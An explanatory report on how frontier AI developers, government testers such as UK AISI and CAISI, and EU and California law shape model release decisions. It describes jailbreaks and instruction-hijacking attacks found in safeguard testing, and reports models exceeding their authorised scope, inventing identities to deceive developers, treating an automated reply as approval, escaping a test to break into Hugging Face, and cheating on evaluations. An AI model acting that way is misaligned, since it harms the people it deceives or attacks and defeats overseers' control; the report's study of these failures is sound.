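# How frontier AI developers involve governments and the public in decisions to release models

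## Who takes part in deciding whether an AI model is released?

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The same model can help a student with an essay, a programmer with a bug and a criminal with a cyberattack, so it matters who can use it and under what conditions. The release decision is the choice of whether, when and to whom to make a model available, and with what safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

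In most countries, the company alone decides whether to release a model. No law there requires a regulator to approve the model first, as medicines regulators do for new drugs. Governments, outside researchers and the public take part only to the extent that the company invites them or a narrower law requires it to give them information. People have debated how involved these groups should be since at least 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model but withheld the full version.

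### From finished training to general availability

Training produces a large file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The next steps vary by company and often overlap, but they usually happen in roughly the following order.

Employees use the model for programming, research and testing the model itself before any customer can use it. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal use.

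Before a company releases a model, the model goes through pre-deployment testing. Much of this is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find out what harm it can be made to do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the main subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. The testers include company staff, outside specialists, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test under voluntary agreements with the developers.

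The company then compares the results with its safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards and what those safeguards must be. People the company has appointed approve the release, refuse it or ask for more safeguards.

Many models next go to a limited preview, a kind of staged release in which a small set of chosen customers gets access before general availability. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as time to monitor malicious users and study possible harms, and says that substantial research takes several weeks and sometimes years.

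General availability usually means paid access. Customers send requests to the company's computers and receive answers, but the weights stay on those computers, so the company can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. When the model becomes generally available, the company normally publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Some developers publish a model's weights. They cannot recall the model afterwards, because every download is a complete copy, and a user with modest skill can train the safeguards away. A staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure until the developer is ready to publish them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, they leaked 12 days after the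 hosted release.

### Four levels of influence

Outsiders can take part in a release decision to very different degrees, from reading a system card to having the power to stop a launch. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Sherry Arnstein, 1969) provides a scale for such differences, drawn from city planning. It ranks the ways in which American urban-renewal and anti-poverty programmes involved poor residents by how much power the residents had over the result. On the two lowest of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials manage citizens and do not listen to them. Arnstein grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as "tokenism", in which citizens may hear and speak but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, citizens respectively bargain as equals, hold most of the decision-making seats or run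 the programme.

For release decisions, four levels are enough.

| Level | What the outsider can do | Nearest rungs on Arnstein's ladder | Example in a model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn about the model or the decision | Informing | A regulator receives test results; the public reads a system card |
| Consulted | Give views or findings, which the company may follow or ignore | Consultation, placation | A government institute tests a model and reports its findings to the company |
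| Veto | Stop or hold up a release, without power to order one | Partnership, delegated power | Licensing: the company may not release until an authority approves |
| Decider | Make the release decision | Delegated power, citizen control | A public body chooses whether, when and with what safeguards a model comes out |

A company that only consults an outside body can release a model over that body's objection, which a veto would prevent. If a government laboratory finds a serious flaw and the company delays its launch by a month to repair it, the laboratory has had real influence, but it was only consulted if the company could have launched anyway. Arnstein's example of a veto is Philadelphia, where a residents' council held five of eleven seats on a planning committee. City officials could not send a plan onward until the residents' council had reviewed it and the two sides had settled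 their differences. The elected city council also kept a final veto under federal law, so more than one party can hold a veto.

The consulted level includes public consultation, an organised request for the views of people outside the company, and deliberation, in which participants receive information and discuss it before giving their views. Arnstein thought consultation by itself was "a sham" because nobody has to act on the answers, but her own cases are more mixed. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid too much at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that these shops gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up new credit institutions instead. Elsewhere, surveys found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds most, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggested that playgrounds might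 not have ranked so high if the women had known that free health insurance was possible. What people know about their choices affects the value of a consultation, whoever makes the final decision.

Outsiders' influence also depends on when they are involved. Arnstein observed that people who receive information late in the planning have little opportunity to influence the plan. A system card published on launch day has this limit, because the company has already decided to release the model. Consultation can have the most influence during testing and the limited preview, while the company can still easily change the model or its safeguards. An authority could veto paid access even after launch by ordering the company to withdraw the model, but it would have to veto an open-weight release before the weights are published. Outsiders could also make more general decisions before any particular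 launch, such as setting the danger thresholds in a safety framework, and leave the company to apply them.

The ladder fits AI imperfectly. Arnstein wrote about people with almost no power, but the outsiders here include the state, which can press a company through contracts or the threat of legislation even where it has no formal say over a release. Giving the government a say also doesn't necessarily give the public one. In a dispute Arnstein reported, Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that city councils represent the community, and Adam Walinsky replied that Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people, did not get its first congressman until 1968, after a lawsuit. It therefore makes sense to place governments and the public on the ladder separately.

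### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version because it feared deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Over the next nine months it released four sizes of the model, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

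OpenAI let four outside research organisations study the full GPT-2 model before its release, and wrote in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan. In a survey by Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use without other checks. OpenAI still released the model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". On the scale above, the company consulted the researchers but weighed the evidence itself. The public could contact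 OpenAI by email and later through an online form. OpenAI also testified in Congress, talked with policymakers and urged governments to monitor the effects of AI more systematically, but it did not ask any government for permission to release the model.

Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. One company's caution, or a veto over that company, delays access only while others cannot build the same thing or choose not to publish it. The episode also left open who should choose the early testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, partly so that auditors need not fear losing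 their access after an unflattering report.

Governments became involved in July 2023, when seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised internal and external red-teaming. They also promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and limitations. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They would give governments and the public more information, but the companies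 did not promise to show a model to a government before release or to wait for its consent.

The commitments were also not legally binding. The White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations, which would need new legislation. An Associated Press report published by PBS on the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), said the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies' public conduct against their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The study found no mechanism for monitoring the promises, and their wording was often too vague to make clear what would count as keeping them. Because the scores rely on public information,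 a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as well as inaction, though a company can hardly keep a promise to report publicly without disclosing anything.

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 gave governments a part in testing AI models. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and the leading developers agreed that tests for dangerous capabilities should be run before and after deployment, and governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders carry them out. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, to do this work. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the world should not rely on companies "to mark their own homework". *Safety Testing* contains no provision for a model that fails, so it offered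 governments only consultation. Its only provision for the public was the aim of supporting trust in AI safety. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said at the summit that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made the most far-reaching promise of the period. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. This comes close to a veto, but the company holds it, because the company sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Home governments could give input on the thresholds "as appropriate" and receive details too sensitive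 to publish. As for the public, the companies undertook to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so.

The Seoul commitments were also voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* but said that other regulation would have to accompany them. The companies had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in early 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with a published policy. Ten of them had signed the commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics,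 the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are not on the list.

### Why the company decides by default

Where no statute requires a licence, a company may legally release a model when it likes, subject to general law on matters such as fraud and liability. None of the agreements of 2023 and 2024 changed this. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments assigned developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems, which places the duty on the companies that already decide whether to release them.

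Another, practical reason is that the developer has the weights, the test results and most of the people who understand them. Sunak said that before November 2023 only developers were testing new models for safety. The new British institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the following year's models. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said in Seoul that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models. An authority in that position could hardly have used a veto well, because it would have had to rely on the company's own evidence. Government testing has grown since then, and some jurisdictions now require developers to report on their models, but a duty to report does not by itself require the company to wait for an answer.

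## What do government testers see before a release, and what have they changed?

UK AISI and CAISI are the government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements, and neither is a regulator. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. Both report their findings to the developer, which decides what to repair and when to launch. The best-documented results are repairs to safeguards. It is much harder to show that a test by either body changed a launch date or stopped a launch.

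### The agreements

UK AISI was the first to start, announcing in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. In April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

The American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with developers that August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic would each give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would study how to measure and reduce risks and, with UK AISI, suggest safety improvements to the companies.

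Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI early in President Trump's second term, and the testing continued. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, giving the US government early access to models from five large developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not name the models, and the agreements also cover tests after release, so the total does not show how often a developer received findings in time to act on them before launch.

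UK AISI signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. It announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, on the same day as CAISI did.

### How a test works

In the simplest form of access, testers send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. This shows how the finished product behaves, but if the model refuses a request, testers don't learn what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards. NIST reported that developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use information about threats that they could not share with a company's staff. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

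Some testers also learn how the safeguards work. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also turned off some protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI model versions ranging from one with no protection to one with every safeguard. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They could also see the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each attempt, and so judge how close they were to getting through.

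The joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 shows the usual methods. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a "limited period" of access, without giving its length. The two institutes examined cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. They asked the model questions with known answers, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, and had scientific experts watch it work. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

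The testers compared o1 with earlier models to see how much the new release added. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model. UK AISI used a different set of 47 challenges and found that o1 solved 36% of the tasks at "apprentice" level, against 46% for the best earlier model. NIST concluded that o1 performed about as well as the earlier models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography, and warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools. They adapted their own software to help it recover from mistakes, but a better-adjusted version might have scored higher.

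The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December 2024. They published a summary on 18 December, but UK AISI withheld its biology results. The summary mentions no change to the model, its safeguards or its launch date because of the test.

After receiving a report, the developer may fix a weakness, dispute it or launch anyway. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, and neither of its announcements mentions a duty to act on a finding or delay a launch.

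The two bodies mostly look for dangers to national security, which leaves out other harms a model might do. When the British government renamed its institute from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as a priority. UK AISI still studies some social questions, and has since published research on how chatbots persuade people, flatter them and inform or misinform voters, but these were general studies rather than checks on a particular release.

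### Repairs to ChatGPT Agent and to Anthropic's filters

The clearest evidence that government testing changes products comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025.

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI staff used early access to study how the system worked before its release, then attacked the released version. They found two previously unreported security flaws. At first they thought other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting either one. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent's instructions. In about half of their attempts, the combined attack would have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business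 day of CAISI's report.

This test changed the safeguards but not the release or its date, because the product was already on sale. It also shows why the length of access matters, since the team would have reported two harmless flaws if it had stopped at its first conclusion.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI on a different danger, the use of its models to help make biological weapons. From May 2025 its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting around a model's safeguards that work for many harmful requests. They tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they tested it again, with meetings about once a week. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI retrained some filters, corrected faults in the product and changed how it enforced its rules. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. A successful attack took sophisticated methods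 and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker.

The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI described it as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any single launch. It reported no delay to either product. Some of the failures would have been much harder for a criminal to find, since OpenAI had given the testers inside information and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

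Anthropic's account covers its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both institutes tested several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. They got past early versions by disguising harmful requests or adding false claims about who had approved them. In most cases Anthropic patched the weakness or improved the filter. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. Anthropic made some of these changes before launch and others after, and reported no change to a launch date.

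Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success, and they chose which weaknesses to describe. UK AISI did support the general picture. It welcomed both accounts and said the work was meant to inform governments about risks and help developers secure their systems. Its wider results also show progress. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the British technology ministry (DSIT) in December 2025, reported that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours from one generation of models to the next, about a 40-fold increase. The developers' own work may account for much of that gain, and UK AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

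Anthropic also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for nuclear misuse and has used it on real conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and offered only a limited preview.

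UK AISI's testers first gave the model exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The testers then used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

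The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. These results apply only to the version tested, and a developer can keep improving a model. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

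UK AISI's results came out after Anthropic had announced the restricted launch, and the institute did not claim that its test had affected the safeguards, the date or the decision to limit access. Its practical advice was for organisations that might be attacked, and included installing security updates and controlling who has access to their systems.

Test results do not seem to settle how a company launches a model, since OpenAI and Anthropic had comparable results from the same government laboratory and were free to make different decisions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics took such similar scores, together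 with the quite different launches, as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026. The main concern was whether the model would stay within its instructions. The testers placed it in a simulated security exercise that limited which systems it was allowed to attack. They switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no real systems were involved.

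In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a rate of 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, though in a smaller set of tests. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Even after the testers rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

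Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. UK AISI regarded awareness of the simulation as the test's main limitation, because a model that detects signs of an artificial environment may act differently in a real one. The institute judged from the run records and earlier incidents that similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

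OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two findings can both be true, because a model can behave better on average and worse in one dangerous situation. OpenAI tested ordinary programming work, while UK AISI's outside test drew attention to a dangerous situation by using a hacking exercise without the usual filters.

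OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and UK AISI published its own account on 28 September. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before launch, but in the system card's overview it gave reasons other than UK AISI's findings. It had concluded from its own investigation that Astra reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It had also tightened its internal controls after its agents escaped from a company test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. UK AISI's findings may have added to the case for stronger safeguards, but the public evidence does not show that they changed a particular safeguard or the launch date.

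OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. UK AISI had reported the same kind of failure in GPT-6 Astra and may have influenced what OpenAI looked for, but OpenAI set and applied the standard.

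### What a short test can miss

It is easier for a pre-release test to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. UK AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt on the simulated networks, and its performance was still improving at that limit. A laboratory with less time or computing power would have measured weaker performance. UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to study how a model reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right.

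Tests also go out of date quickly. UK AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished. A set-up error had given both models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to take old systems offline and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier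 as outdated. Neither article reports any effect on OpenAI's release plans.

Realistic tests can themselves be risky. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Its investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant harmful code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person rejected the code. The investigators found no real-world harm.

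This episode led Anthropic to pause some outside cyber evaluations and tighten its containment and monitoring, and led UK AISI to make its own testing systems more secure. A few weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had welcomed both institutes into its development process only a year earlier, but a developer can withdraw voluntary access at any time.

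### CAISI's money, leadership and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It is supposed to use that money to examine models from five of the world's largest AI developers. If a British test that took five months to build can lose its value within the year, CAISI will struggle to keep its own tests hard enough on a much smaller budget.

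The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign only days after he took charge. Some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

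In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who wanted security to count for more in model evaluations. The White House also had CAISI remove its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, although the Hindustan Times article does not report that the agreements ended. CAISI went on testing models and sharing results within the government. At least one finding still reached the public in July, when Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

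Despite the halt, a developer can still receive a private report and fix a fault, but the public and outside researchers have little more than the company's account of what the testers found. OpenAI has asked for a stronger CAISI. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems. The company also wants a single national set of rules, so it has its own reasons to prefer a capable federal tester. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that excessive testing could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it.

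In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre remained part of the Commerce Department.

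Critics fear that this will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, saw a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter. He thinks this favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

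Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The argument about influence has some merit, because the centre cannot block a release itself and depends on reaching officials who can put pressure on the company.

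The Associated Press reported no case of an altered finding, so the critics' main fear is unconfirmed. However, Cairncross helped to stop the centre's publications and was then due to supervise some of its leaders. Without published results, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had softened a report. The hoped-for money had also not arrived by November, when the budget was still $10 million.

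## What must developers report to regulators by law?

Frontier AI developers can leave voluntary testing programmes, but the European Union and California require them by law to report to regulators. Laws in New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. All four jurisdictions require documents about models and reports of serious incidents. None requires a regulator's approval before a release, although the EU can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. China, by contrast, requires companies to complete an official filing before they open a generative AI service to the public.

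The US federal government had its own reporting rule for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to report their training plans, their measures to protect the weights, and their red-teaming results to the government. The order did not require them to wait for the government's consent. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the current federal arrangements for frontier models are voluntary.

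### The European Union

The EU's AI Act identifies the most powerful models by how much computation was used to train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the threshold is under review. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a company can estimate it before anyone tests the model.

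The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission months before release. The company can argue that its model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and the company may ask it to reconsider after six months if there is new evidence.

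After notification, the company must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models have fewer duties, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material.

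Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company has five business days after adopting its safety framework to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

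The company also writes a model report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it has sent an interim version. Officials may therefore have little or no time to study the evidence before customers start using the model. The public sees less than officials do, because the Code calls for published summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

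The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for the first report. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

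The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

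*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the EU AI Act does not make release conditional on an evaluation. Article 92 allows one if the company's documents are not enough to check compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. After that, the Commission can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This amounts to a veto, but the Commission has to initiate and justify it, and the release goes ahead if the Commission does nothing.

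### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the developer's response to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

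Before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model, a developer must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. The company can include all this in a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 therefore makes part of most frontier developers' existing practice mandatory. Under the law, a limited preview for customers counts as a release, but giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not.

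SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives the state attorney general a reason to compare a company's safety claims with its conduct.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) says that these are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. Because this requirement applies before release, the state can learn about risks from a model that no customer has used. The summaries are confidential, and according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an amendment to the bill removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

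The third kind of report concerns a "critical safety incident", for which the law has four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
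- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
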